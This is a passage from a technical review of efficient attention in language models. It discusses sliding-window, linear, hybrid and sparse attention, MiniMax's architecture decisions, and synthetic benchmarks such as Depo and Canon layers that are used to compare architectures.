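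In the study's four additional measurements, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the 512-token window again had the best average of the methods with fixed memory. On RULER, a collection of retrieval and tracking tasks that includes needle tests, the window scored 22.7 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, and full attention scored 98.6 percent.

### What a tie on the six tests is worth

Applied to Llama 3.1 8B, STILL averages 72.5 percent on the six multiple-choice tests, and the untrained 64-token window averages 71.8 percent. On the 4,000-token needle test, STILL scores 86.2 percent, while a 512-token window scores 19.0 percent. The multiple-choice results alone don't show which method can recall distant text.

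Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own method. When they replaced their rule for choosing tokens with a cruder one, the six-test average fell by half a point, while accuracy on short needle tests fell from 42.6 to 23.1 percent. They explain that the six tests have relatively short contexts, so a model's ability to keep distant evidence doesn't limit its score.

Converting a model to linear attention is meant to reduce the compute needed for long texts, but these tests don't measure long-term memory, the ability that matters most for that purpose. A converted model that keeps 99 percent of the average score may have good long-term memory or almost none. The window's tie with QRWKV6 is good evidence that the tests require little long-term memory, but only weak evidence that either method can replace full attention. The case is clearer for LoLCATs, because the ablation by Benfeghoul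 and colleagues shows that most of its success on these tests came from a window it already contained.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues nevertheless recommend the window to anyone who needs small, fixed memory use. It is easy to use, and in their timings on a small test network, it generated text faster than linear attention at every window size. A 64-token window also needed the least memory of any method, but a 512-token window, the size that did best on GSM8K, needed more than either linear attention or LoLCATs.

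They list several limits of their study. They tested windows only without extra training, although earlier work found that training improves them, and they propose comparing the two approaches at equal training budgets. They also left out smarter rules for choosing which old tokens to keep, models that retain full attention in some layers, extremely large models, and tasks in which a model works as an agent. The study also doesn't cover large models trained with windows, which MiniMax has compared with full attention.

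## MiniMax's comparison of full and reduced attention

The conversions in the previous section started from models that other companies had trained. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, was choosing an attention mechanism for its own large models, and it changed its choice twice in a year and a half. MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) used mostly linear attention, M2 (October 2025) used full attention in every layer, and M3 (June 2026) returned to a reduced form. The company published some of the tests behind each decision and said that the benchmarks it relied on for the first had misled it.

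### Linear attention that passed the standard tests

MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them for each token. Seven of every eight layers use lightning attention, a fast implementation of linear attention, and the eighth uses full attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the small-scale experiments that led to this mixture. Purely linear models did about as well as full attention on most tests but failed to find a planted piece of information in a long text. Using full attention in every eighth layer fixed this.

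The researchers also tried a sliding window in place of the linear layers, again with full attention in every eighth layer. The table gives their results for models with 3 billion parameters.

| Layers between the full-attention layers | Average of six multiple-choice tests | Needle test |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 256 tokens | 54.3 | 40.9 |
| Window of 512 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| Window of 1,024 | 53.4 | 41.6 |
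| Linear attention | 55.2 | 98.0 |

The multiple-choice averages are within two points of each other, but on the needle test the linear hybrid scored at least 40 points higher than every window hybrid. The researchers attributed this gap to the linear layers' larger memory, since their running totals hold more numbers than a full-attention layer carries forward when it is computed one token at a time. That explanation is doubtful, because the purely linear models had the same kind of memory in every layer and failed the needle test.

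They then compared full attention with the linear hybrid in larger models with 28 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. BBH consists of difficult reasoning puzzles, and MATH of competition mathematics problems.

| Test | Full attention | Linear hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| BBH | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| MATH | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4 | 47.4 |

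The hybrid scored higher on six of the eight tests in this comparison. But the full-attention model solved only 1 in 20 MATH problems, so even a design that was worse at long chains of reasoning could hardly have scored much lower. The MMLU tie is more informative because both models scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but MMLU questions are short.

### Deficits in multi-hop reasoning

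After releasing M2, MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench during the development of Text-01. At a larger scale, however, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". Multi-hop tasks require combining several facts in sequence, such as finding a book's author in one part of a text and the author's birthplace in another.

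LongBench was the only one of the four tests with long inputs, and its texts average only about 8,000 tokens. By the time of the article, MiniMax considered all four saturated.

The company responded by developing proxy metrics, tests that take little compute and are meant to predict performance on the more compute-intensive tasks it cared about. It adjusted the hybrid until the model seemed to match full attention on these tests. MiniMax then doubted the result because it had not checked whether the proxies still predicted real performance in even larger models. A tie on a proxy is also weaker evidence when designers have tuned the model to produce it.

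This account is the only evidence for the multi-hop deficits. MiniMax gives no scores, does not name the proxy tests, and does not say which full-attention model it used for comparison. The tasks and the model size seem to have changed together, so the deficits may have depended on scale, or harder tests might have exposed them in the small models too.

Other evidence supports the company's caution about proxies. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on long inputs and found that synthetic needle tests, on which most of the models scored perfectly, did not reliably predict performance on more realistic tasks such as summarizing documents.

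### Full attention against a window hybrid in M2

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (May 2026) gives the numbers behind the switch to full attention. M2 has 230 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active for each token. The team replaced part of its full attention with a sliding window and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Some versions used the sliding window in whole layers, and others used it in some of the heads of each layer. The table compares the full-attention model with one such hybrid before fine-tuning.

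| Test | What the model has to do | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several needles, 32K tokens | Report several hidden numbers | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, common words, 32K tokens | List the most frequent words | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, several needles, 128K tokens | As above, in a longer text | 99 | 93 |
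| RULER, common words, 128K tokens | As above, in a longer text | 90 | 72 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | Infer what numbered labels mean | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | Translate with the help of a grammar book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | The same in the other direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The models probably tied on MMLU and MATH because the texts were short. When a text is shorter than the window, sliding-window attention computes exactly what full attention does. MiniMax does not report its window size, but an exam question with a few solved examples takes up a few thousand tokens at most, so much or all of it probably fit. Even with the untrained 64-token window in the previous section, the models kept most of their original MMLU scores. The MATH scores are more informative than those in the Text-01 experiments because this time both models solved most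 of the problems.

RULER, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) of NVIDIA, is a set of generated tasks of adjustable length. Hsieh's team built it because plain needle tests had become too easy. Almost all of the 17 models they tested were nearly perfect at finding one needle, but only half scored satisfactorily on RULER's 13 tasks at 32,000 tokens. The tasks fall into four groups: finding needles, tracing chains of facts, counting across the whole text, and answering questions with distracting documents added. In the several-needles task, sentences in the text assign "magic numbers" to different keywords, and the model must report the number for each keyword it is asked about.

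The common-words task shows why length matters. The model reads a long numbered list and must name the ten most common words. In the usual setup, described in *Learning how to Forget* (2026), ten words appear 30 times each and all the others three times each. A longer list contains more uncommon words, but the common ones still appear 30 times each. If the words are in random order, a window that covers a fraction $f$ of the list contains each common word about $30f$ times and each uncommon word about $3f$ times. A 4,000-token window covers an eighth of a 32,000-token list and contains each common word about four times, which is enough to make it stand out. In a 128,000-token list, the same window contains each common word about once, along with many uncommon words that also appear once, so the model has to count across the whole list. The hybrid still scored 72, presumably because part of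 its attention could reach the whole text.

MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book) requires a model to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the internet, so the model has to rely on the material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the two standard extracts from the grammar book, which are about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens long. The shorter one includes a complete bilingual word list. To translate a sentence, a model has to look up several words in distant parts of the prompt and apply grammar rules found elsewhere, so one failed lookup can spoil the translation. This may explain why the gaps here, 15.0 and 17.6 points, are among the largest in the table. The scores measure similarity to a reference translation. MiniMax gives no result for a model without the grammar book, so the floor is unknown.

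The gap on HELMET is only three points. In this test, the model sees many examples, such as customer questions, each marked with a number that stands for its category, and then assigns a number to a new question. Yen and colleagues include equally many examples of every category, so a window of recent text probably still covers many of the categories. Distant text would then matter less than it does for translation.

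MiniMax reports no error bars or repeated runs. The large gaps are still unlikely to come from the choice of test items. Even if the common-words score came from only 100 lists, the 18-point gap would be more than three standard errors. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

### Mixed results after fine-tuning

MiniMax then fine-tuned both models and tested them on general and agent tasks. In an agent task, the model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

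| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 38.9 | 39.6 | +0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 75.3 | 72.7 | −2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 80.1 | −0.4 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 | +4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 | −4.5 |
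| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 26.7 | 23.8 | −2.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 | −4.1 |
| GAIA-103 (assistant tasks) | 53.4 | 51.5 | −1.9 |
| XBench-ds (web search) | 58.0 | 63.0 | +5.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 | +5.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 | −11.5 |

Full attention won seven tests, the hybrid won four, and they tied on AIME. Many of the gaps are only a few questions. The GAIA scores correspond to 55 and 53 solved tasks out of 103, and each model solved 26 of the 30 AIME problems. Each part of τ²-Bench has about a hundred tasks, so the hybrid's lead in retail is less than one standard error, and its deficit in telecom, the largest in the table, is about two.

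MiniMax concludes that the hybrid did significantly worse on benchmarks with more than 32,000 tokens of context and that the differences on shorter ones were small and mixed. This fits the results before fine-tuning. But MiniMax does not report the input lengths for each test, and tests of the same kind give opposite results, with the hybrid losing by four points on one web-search test and winning by five on the other. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the whole ablation "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention", which is a fair reading of the fine-tuning table.

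Besides quality, MiniMax based its decision on the software for running linear and sparse attention, which it found less mature. For example, linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and it was harder to reuse stored results when many requests began with the same text, as requests from agents often do.

### A hybrid made from a full-attention model

The team made the M2 hybrids by converting layers of a pretrained model to windowed attention instead of training from scratch. In the October article, MiniMax explained that models form many of their long-range attention patterns early in pretraining and that further training can hardly change them. Two kinds of attention head are especially important. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps the model repeat what followed it, and a retrieval head finds a relevant fact far back in the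 text. Such a head can no longer attend beyond the window if its layer is converted. MiniMax considered finding these heads and leaving them with full attention, but judged it nearly impossible to find them all.

The ablation therefore shows that converting a trained model to this kind of hybrid hurt its use of long texts, but not that a hybrid trained from scratch would have the same problem. Other developers have released models that combine sliding windows with full attention, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, and MiniMax recommended them to readers interested in the approach.

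The report also leaves out much of the comparison. It says that every hybrid the team tried did worse on retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples, but it gives scores for only one and does not state that hybrid's window size or share of full attention.

### Choosing which blocks of text to read

M3 limits attention in a different way. In MiniMax Sparse Attention, each token still attends to only a small part of the text, but the model chooses that part according to the content. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small set of extra queries and keys scores every earlier token, and each block gets the score of its best token:

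$$M_b = \max_{j \in b} \frac{q\, k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each group of attention heads then applies ordinary attention to the current block and the 15 highest-scoring others, at most 2,048 tokens in total. For a text of a million tokens, this reduces the compute for attention by a factor of 28. Memory use still grows with the length of the text, because the scoring step needs a key for every earlier token.

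Lai and colleagues tested the design in models with 109 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens. One model used sparse attention for nearly all of its training. Another used full attention for the first 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to sparse attention.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
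| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from the start has the highest score in every row, and the converted model has the lowest in four of the five. This is consistent with MiniMax's view that converting a model late is a handicap, although these results again have no error bars.

The team trained the converted model on another 140 billion tokens of long text and tested it at 128,000 tokens, the length at which the M2 hybrid had fallen behind. It scored 72.1 on RULER, compared with 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, compared with 46.5. Since this model was also a conversion, late conversion alone does not seem to explain the M2 hybrid's losses. A converted model can apparently keep its long-range abilities if its heads can still reach any part of the text, though the two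 experiments also differed in model size and training.

This paper's comparison with a window is more limited. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues replaced the blocks that sparse attention chooses with the first block and a window of recent tokens, keeping the total budget the same. This baseline's perplexity on text from agent tasks stayed higher than that of sparse attention throughout training. Unlike the M2 hybrid, the baseline had no full-attention layers, and the team reports no accuracy scores for it.

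MiniMax said in its M3 announcement that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities". Lai and colleagues leave closing a remaining gap in long-context retrieval to future work. Their RULER results also provide little evidence about the multi-hop weakness found in the Text-01 hybrid. The closest task is variable tracking, in which a text scatters statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", and the model must name every variable with the value 12345. Full attention scored 97.8 and the converted model 96.8, so both were near the maximum score. The published tests also stop at 128,000 tokens, although M3 accepts a million.

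### Nineteen short tests and two long ones

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (June 2026) reports the kind of controlled comparison that the M2 ablation lacks. Qiao, Xu and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same data, with nearly the same number of parameters. Their hybrids alternate full-attention layers with layers that use either a sliding window or one of three recurrent designs, including MiniMax's lightning attention.

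On ordinary text, the loss of every hybrid closely matched that of full attention. To measure the use of distant text, the team computed perplexity over a selected set $K$ of tokens only:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \ell_t\right)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's loss on token $t$. A token belongs to $K$ if a reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicts it well with the whole document but much worse with only a nearby piece of it. The documents average 13,317 tokens, and only 78 of these qualify. If a model's loss on these tokens rose by a full point, its average loss over the whole document would rise by only about 0.006. The same dilution may affect the perplexities on agent tasks that Lai and colleagues report for their large models, which differ by less than one percent between full and sparse attention.

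On the selected tokens, the hybrids differed widely early in training and then converged. Qiao and colleagues traced the long-range ability to the full-attention layers. When they limited those layers to about 2,000 tokens at test time, LongPPL rose sharply, whereas limiting the other layers changed it little. A hybrid with a 2,048-token window also learned retrieval more slowly than one with a 128-token window. Their explanation is that a large window already contains most of what a model needs to predict the next word, so the full-attention layers gain less from learning to look further back.

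The team then tested three designs on 19 short benchmarks and on two long ones, RULER and LongBench, with up to 16,000 tokens of context. The last design omits position information from the full-attention layers.

| Model | Parameters | 19 short tests | RULER | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.22 billion | 38.1 | 25.1 | 15.1 |
| 128-token window hybrid | 0.22 billion | 38.0 | 35.3 | 15.9 |
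| The same, without position information | 0.22 billion | 37.9 | 44.8 | 16.4 |
| Full attention | 0.66 billion | 40.5 | 47.2 | 18.4 |
| 128-token window hybrid | 0.66 billion | 41.3 | 46.1 | 17.5 |
| The same, without position information | 0.66 billion | 41.3 | 52.9 | 19.0 |

The short tests barely distinguish the designs, and they could hardly do so when the models score this close to chance. Guessing would average about 35 percent on the 19 tests, and the models score only three to six points higher. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, all six models score exactly 50 percent, as a model that always gave the same answer would. The seven-task average for the small hybrids in an earlier section has the same problem.

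The designs score differently on RULER, and at the smaller size both hybrids beat full attention. But the average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. For the larger models, omitting position information raised the average on the needle tasks from 65.9 to 82.3 percent but lowered the score for finding the three most frequent words in a text from 35.0 to 0.5. Qiao and colleagues emphasize the gain in retrieval, which also counts heavily in the RULER average because eight of its 13 tasks are needle tasks.

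These results do not contradict MiniMax's. The study's largest model has 0.66 billion parameters, and its longest tests use 32,000 tokens, where the M2 hybrid also did about as well as full attention. On variable tracking, no model scored above 8.2 percent, so the test could not have revealed a weakness in multi-hop reasoning like the one MiniMax described.

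## Synthetic tasks built to separate architectures

Small research models score no higher than 8.2 percent on many hard language tasks, which is too low to rank architectures. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025, revised 2026) proposes training these models on artificial tasks that each require one skill, which can make the differences between architectures large enough to see. It is the fullest attempt so far to replace uninformative benchmarks in this way.

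### Runs that differ only by chance

A typical academic comparison trains models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and reports gains of a point or two. Allen-Zhu trained one transformer design at this scale with eight random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed alone moved accuracy by 2 to 4 points on several tests, including up to 4 on LAMBADA and 3 on BoolQ. The differences were larger on tests where the model had to write its answer, reaching 9 points on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents. Scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

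A possible reason is that small models pick up some skills suddenly and at unpredictable times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to finish repeating a string of digits. All ten models learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. The researchers inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy that could do the task into the copy before it, which restored most of the missing ability. A small model's score can therefore depend on whether its training run developed the right attention pattern in time.

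The other problem at this scale is a floor effect. Allen-Zhu designed what may be the simplest question that requires combining two facts. After an introduction that explains the format, the text gives the birth years of three people, such as 1987 for Ann. It always gives these years before it links each person to someone else, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must then complete "Bob was born in the year of".

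Every model scored between 30 and 36 percent, even with no other text in the input, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. The years come from a range of 60, so a model that ignored the text would score under 2 percent. The models had apparently learned to answer with a year from the text, but not to follow the link. As with the small models without attention on RTE and HellaSwag, a tie at this level does not show which architecture reasons better.

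In a one-step version, which gives five birth years and asks directly for one of them, transformers did beat models with linear attention or recurrent memory, even when the surrounding text was 500 tokens or shorter.

### Five tasks that are not shallow

Allen-Zhu sets four rules for a useful synthetic task. The most distinctive is that a network with one or two layers should not be able to solve it. Copying breaks this rule. A transformer typically uses one attention layer to pass information about each word to the next position, and a second to find and repeat the word that followed an earlier mention of the current one. In a test with 500 tokens to copy, a two-layer transformer needed vectors of only 16 numbers, while a one-layer transformer needed at least 128. Success at copying therefore shows little about whether an architecture can use many layers to build one step of reasoning on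 another.

The other rules are that the model must answer without writing intermediate steps, that the test should not depend on texts longer than those in training, and that the skill should matter in real use. Adding ten-digit numbers fails the last rule because a model can use a calculator.

Depo, the first of the five tasks, measures how many steps a model can take internally. Each item describes a ring of nodes, such as

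$$c \to a \to e \to b \to d \to c$$

but lists the links in random order: "e b, c a, d c, a e, b d". The question might be which node comes three steps after $a$. The model has to find $a \to e$, then $e \to b$, then $b \to d$, and output $d$ immediately. In the actual task, the largest rings have 225 to 375 nodes and the questions go up to eight steps. A second version uses smaller rings but names of five to seven tokens, and asks for up to 16 steps. Training mixes all depths and includes many small rings, so that a model can learn one step before two.

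The other tasks test different skills:

- Brevo lists which items depend on which others. The model must name everything a given item depends on, in an order that puts each item after its own dependencies.
- Capo trains a model on invented biographies and measures how many bits of fact it stores per parameter.
- Mano gives nested arithmetic with remainders after division by 23. The expression "+ × 5 7 − 3 9" means (5 × 7) + (3 − 9), which is 29, so the answer is 6.
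- Lano asks the model to write strings that obey an artificial grammar. The strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3, so no symbol reveals its role without the rest of the string.

For every task except Capo, Allen-Zhu trained models of four sizes at three levels of difficulty. The models had 8 or 12 layers and were about the size of the smallest GPT-2 or smaller. Allen-Zhu used this grid because synthetic tasks also have run-to-run noise. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even when comparing the best of eight runs.

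All models also get the same number of training steps, so an architecture that fails learns the skill too slowly but might still learn it with more training. In Capo, each biography appears 100 times. At 1,000 times, the differences between architectures shrink, and even a transformer without its feed-forward layers stores facts about as efficiently as the others.

### An unfair comparison and a missing part

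The study compares the transformer with three designs that carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. Mamba2 is a later version of the recurrent design Mamba. Gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN) both store keys and values in a matrix $S_t$, which they update as

$$\text{GLA: } S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{GDN: } S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

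where the model computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token. GLA lets old information fade and adds the new pair. GDN first looks up what its memory returns for the current key and writes only the correction.

Among the published designs, GLA did worst overall. Mamba2 led on the knowledge tasks Capo and Mano but lagged on reasoning, GDN passed the transformer on Brevo, and the transformer led on Depo and Lano. But Allen-Zhu noticed that Mamba2 and GDN, unlike the transformer and GLA, included a short convolution that mixes each token with its nearest predecessors. Without this convolution, Mamba2 fell to GLA's level. A researcher who compared only the published designs would have credited Mamba2's memory mechanism with a gain that came from the convolution.

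To make the comparison fair, Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same kind of local mixing, in a component called a Canon layer. For a token vector $h_t$ it computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Each $w_i$ is a learned vector of weights, and $\odot$ again multiplies component by component. This is fixed mixing over four tokens. The layer can go before or inside attention, and before or inside the feed-forward layer. Using all four places adds less than half a percent to the parameters of a GPT-2-sized model.

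On Depo, an ordinary transformer trained on questions of up to eight steps scored near zero at four steps. With Canon layers, it scored above 50 percent at eight steps. The table shows how the rankings changed once every model had Canon layers.

| Task | Leader among the published designs | Leader with Canon layers in all designs |
|---|---|---|
| Depo (depth) | Transformer | Transformer, with 2 to 4 times as many steps |
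| Brevo (breadth) | GDN | GDN by a little; Mamba2 last |
| Capo (stored facts) | Mamba2 | Mamba2, GLA and GDN, about 40% above the transformer |
| Mano (arithmetic) | Mamba2 | Near tie, with GLA behind |
| Lano (grammar) | Transformer | Transformer |

Among the fixed-memory designs, GLA gained the most and GDN the least. GLA went from one step to four on an easier version of Depo, and it matched or beat Mamba2. Allen-Zhu infers that much of what the newer designs add to linear attention is an indirect way of mixing neighboring tokens.

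Too little memory does not explain the remaining weakness on Depo. The long-name version with 75 nodes takes under 1,700 bits to describe, while the Mamba2 model's state holds about 1.2 million numbers. The fixed-memory models struggled to reach 99 percent even on questions of one or two steps, and small errors compound over a chain of steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would get all eight steps of a chain right 66 percent of the time, and all 16 steps of a longer one right 44 percent of the time.

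### When random averaging helps

In an earlier experiment on artificial grammars, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li replaced attention with a plain average of recent tokens. This weak model came surprisingly close to a standard transformer, and that result led to Canon layers. In the 2025 study, Allen-Zhu also tried a Canon layer with random weights fixed during training, and it still clearly beat the standard transformer on the synthetic tasks.

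Each component of the vector has its own random weight for each position, which makes information from different positions distinguishable. Using one weight per position for the whole vector instead, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three preceding tokens, can make a model worse.

Fixed random mixing did badly in the earlier experiments with FNet and MixiT, where it replaced attention. Here it helps when added to attention, because it takes over a small job that attention does inefficiently. Attention can then look for distant information using keys that already describe a few neighboring tokens. Testing an operation as a replacement for attention therefore does not show whether it would be a useful addition.

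However, saving one attention layer would not double or quadruple the reasoning depth. Canon layers in only the first block of the network gave a small fraction of the gain, and in some runs Canon layers made no difference to one-step questions while greatly improving deeper ones. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a network learns to answer one-step questions, then two-step ones, and its lower layers have to keep changing to supply what the deeper questions need. Canon layers give the training signal a direct path back to earlier tokens. On this account, the ordinary transformer could catch up with enough training, so the result concerns training efficiency.

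### A task can favor the design it resembles

Synthetic tasks remove the noise of natural text, but someone has to choose their form, and the form can settle the ranking. The clearest example comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which appeared in June 2026. Its linear-map task gives a model 16 random bits $x$ and asks for 16 output bits,

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

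where each row of the matrix $A$ selects three input bits. If the first row selects bits 2, 5 and 11, and these are 1, 1 and 0, the first output bit is 0. The matrix stays the same for the whole training run, so the right place to look never depends on the input.

MLP-Mixer, the fixed-mixing network mentioned at the start, learned this task about ten times faster than a transformer. It was also the only architecture tested that made any progress on inputs twice as long. Its advantage came from the form of the task. The transformer learned almost at once when the researchers biased its attention toward the correct bits, so its whole difficulty had been finding them. A one-layer transformer solved the task, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps.

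The results reversed on the second task, cellular automata, where the transformer beat MLP-Mixer and deeper transformers did better. In this task, each new cell depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row through one of many possible rules, and the model has to infer the rule from earlier rows. Someone who ran only the linear-map task would have concluded that fixed mixing beats attention and that one layer beats twelve, but fixed mixing has done worse than attention as a language model in every direct comparison above.

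Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, chose a task that suits attention. The context is a sequence of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The model also sees a query $e$, related to just one of them at a hidden position $t_0$, and must predict a target $v$ based on the vector that comes next:

$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

where $C$ and $W$ are fixed matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The design closes several shortcuts. Fresh vectors in each item leave nothing to memorize, and because all context vectors come from the same distribution, nothing marks the important one except its relation to the query. It can also be anywhere in the sequence.

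Transformers reached the lowest error that the noise allows. Four other designs that use fixed-size states or long filters (GRU, S4, H3 and Hyena) stopped at much higher errors, although they had the same number of parameters and similar compute. Training them for 30 times as many steps did not close the gap. Even H3 and Hyena fell short, though their designers had built them to do well on older recall tests.

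A two-layer transformer is enough to solve this task, so Allen-Zhu's first rule would exclude the task as shallow. Yet the task separates architectures sharply, which counts against using that rule as a general filter. The result also depends on how the task defines a match. The natural solution is to compute $e_t^{\top} C e$ for every context vector and pick the largest, and attention computes a product of exactly this form when it compares queries with keys. Gonon and colleagues chose correlation partly because it is a natural signal for attention. Their experiment is good evidence of a gap in this kind of retrieval, but the size of the gap may differ for exact matches between words.

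### Twenty-four architectures on sixteen tasks

Testing on many tasks helps guard against any one task favoring a particular design. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 tasks from earlier papers that introduced new architectures, and trained 24 designs on all of them in one setup. The models have only 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. Each run takes about seven minutes on one graphics card, and the full set of 1,152 runs took about 134 hours, so a researcher can test a new design with little compute.

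| Skill | What the 24 designs did |
|---|---|
| Recalling pairs given in the text | Attention best, some delta-rule designs such as GDN's relatives close behind |
| Copying | Attention and several delta-rule designs ahead of Mamba-type models |
| Memorizing a fixed list in training | Almost all did well |
| Counting and sorting by frequency | Hard for nearly all |
| State tracking | Attention and the linear recurrent designs near zero, LSTM and GRU much better |

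State tracking means updating a running result. In one of the two tasks, the model reads digits and gives the last digit of the sum so far, so 2, 7, 5 should produce 2, 9, 4. In the other, it combines rearrangements of five objects. LSTMs and GRUs suit these tasks because they pass each state through a nonlinear function to get the next, but they were poor at recall and copying. Transformers replaced them long ago as the standard language models, so doing better on state tracking alone is a poor guide to general performance.

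The near-zero scores on state tracking can also understate a model's accuracy, because an item counts as correct only if every answer in a sequence of 128 tokens is right. If errors were independent, a model with 95 percent accuracy at each position would score about 0.1 percent, and one with 99 percent accuracy would score about 28 percent. On three other tasks, including memorization, the benchmark scores single tokens, which is far more lenient. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between the memorization and state-tracking scores.

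Zuhri and colleagues report the best result from three learning rates, each ten times the last, and do not repeat runs across seeds. Small models acquire skills suddenly, so a single failure may not be reliable. They also train no language models, so the benchmark offers no direct evidence that its rankings carry over to language.

### What larger language runs confirmed

Allen-Zhu tested the predictions on language, first with 1.3-billion-parameter models. The results matched the predictions most clearly for weak variants. GLA improved markedly with Canon layers and matched GDN, while Mamba2 without its convolution fell to GLA's level. Transformers without position information caught up with ordinary ones once they had Canon layers. The experiments could not confirm the main prediction, that Canon layers improve the standard transformer, because any gain was smaller than the noise.

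Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) extends the preliminary larger runs mentioned in Part 4.1. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The first pair of columns in the table shows averages over 13 common tests, and all scores are for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Architecture | 13-test average | with Canon | MMLU | with Canon | BABILong | with Canon |
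|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| GLA, improved | 67.6 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| GDN, improved | 68.0 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 42.7 | 44.8 |

Canon layers helped transformers in all eight pairs of runs that differed only in the Canon recipe. If the layers had no effect and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary one's final MMLU score with about 30 percent fewer training tokens. At 1.3 billion, its 13-test average was 58.9 after one trillion tokens, compared with 57.7 for the ordinary one after two trillion. The recipe also restricts the transformer's usual position encoding to a quarter of its dimensions, so the runs measure the combined effect of both changes.

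The prediction about GLA and GDN also held. With Canon layers, their averages over 13 tests were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, though GDN still led by one point on MMLU at the largest size.

One of Allen-Zhu's predictions from the synthetic tasks, that adding Canon layers never hurts, failed when the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2 scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU with them. Allen-Zhu calls this a real regression because the model with Canon layers stayed behind the one without them throughout the second half of training.

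The 13-test average is a misleading guide for choosing between the families, because it ranks the ordinary transformer last even though that model beats every fixed-memory model on BABILong by at least 6.5 points. In the one-step birth-year test, every fixed-memory model also scored below the transformers of its size once the text contained 500 unrelated tokens. The synthetic tasks had predicted this pattern, with fixed-memory designs better at storing facts and worse at using what is in the text.

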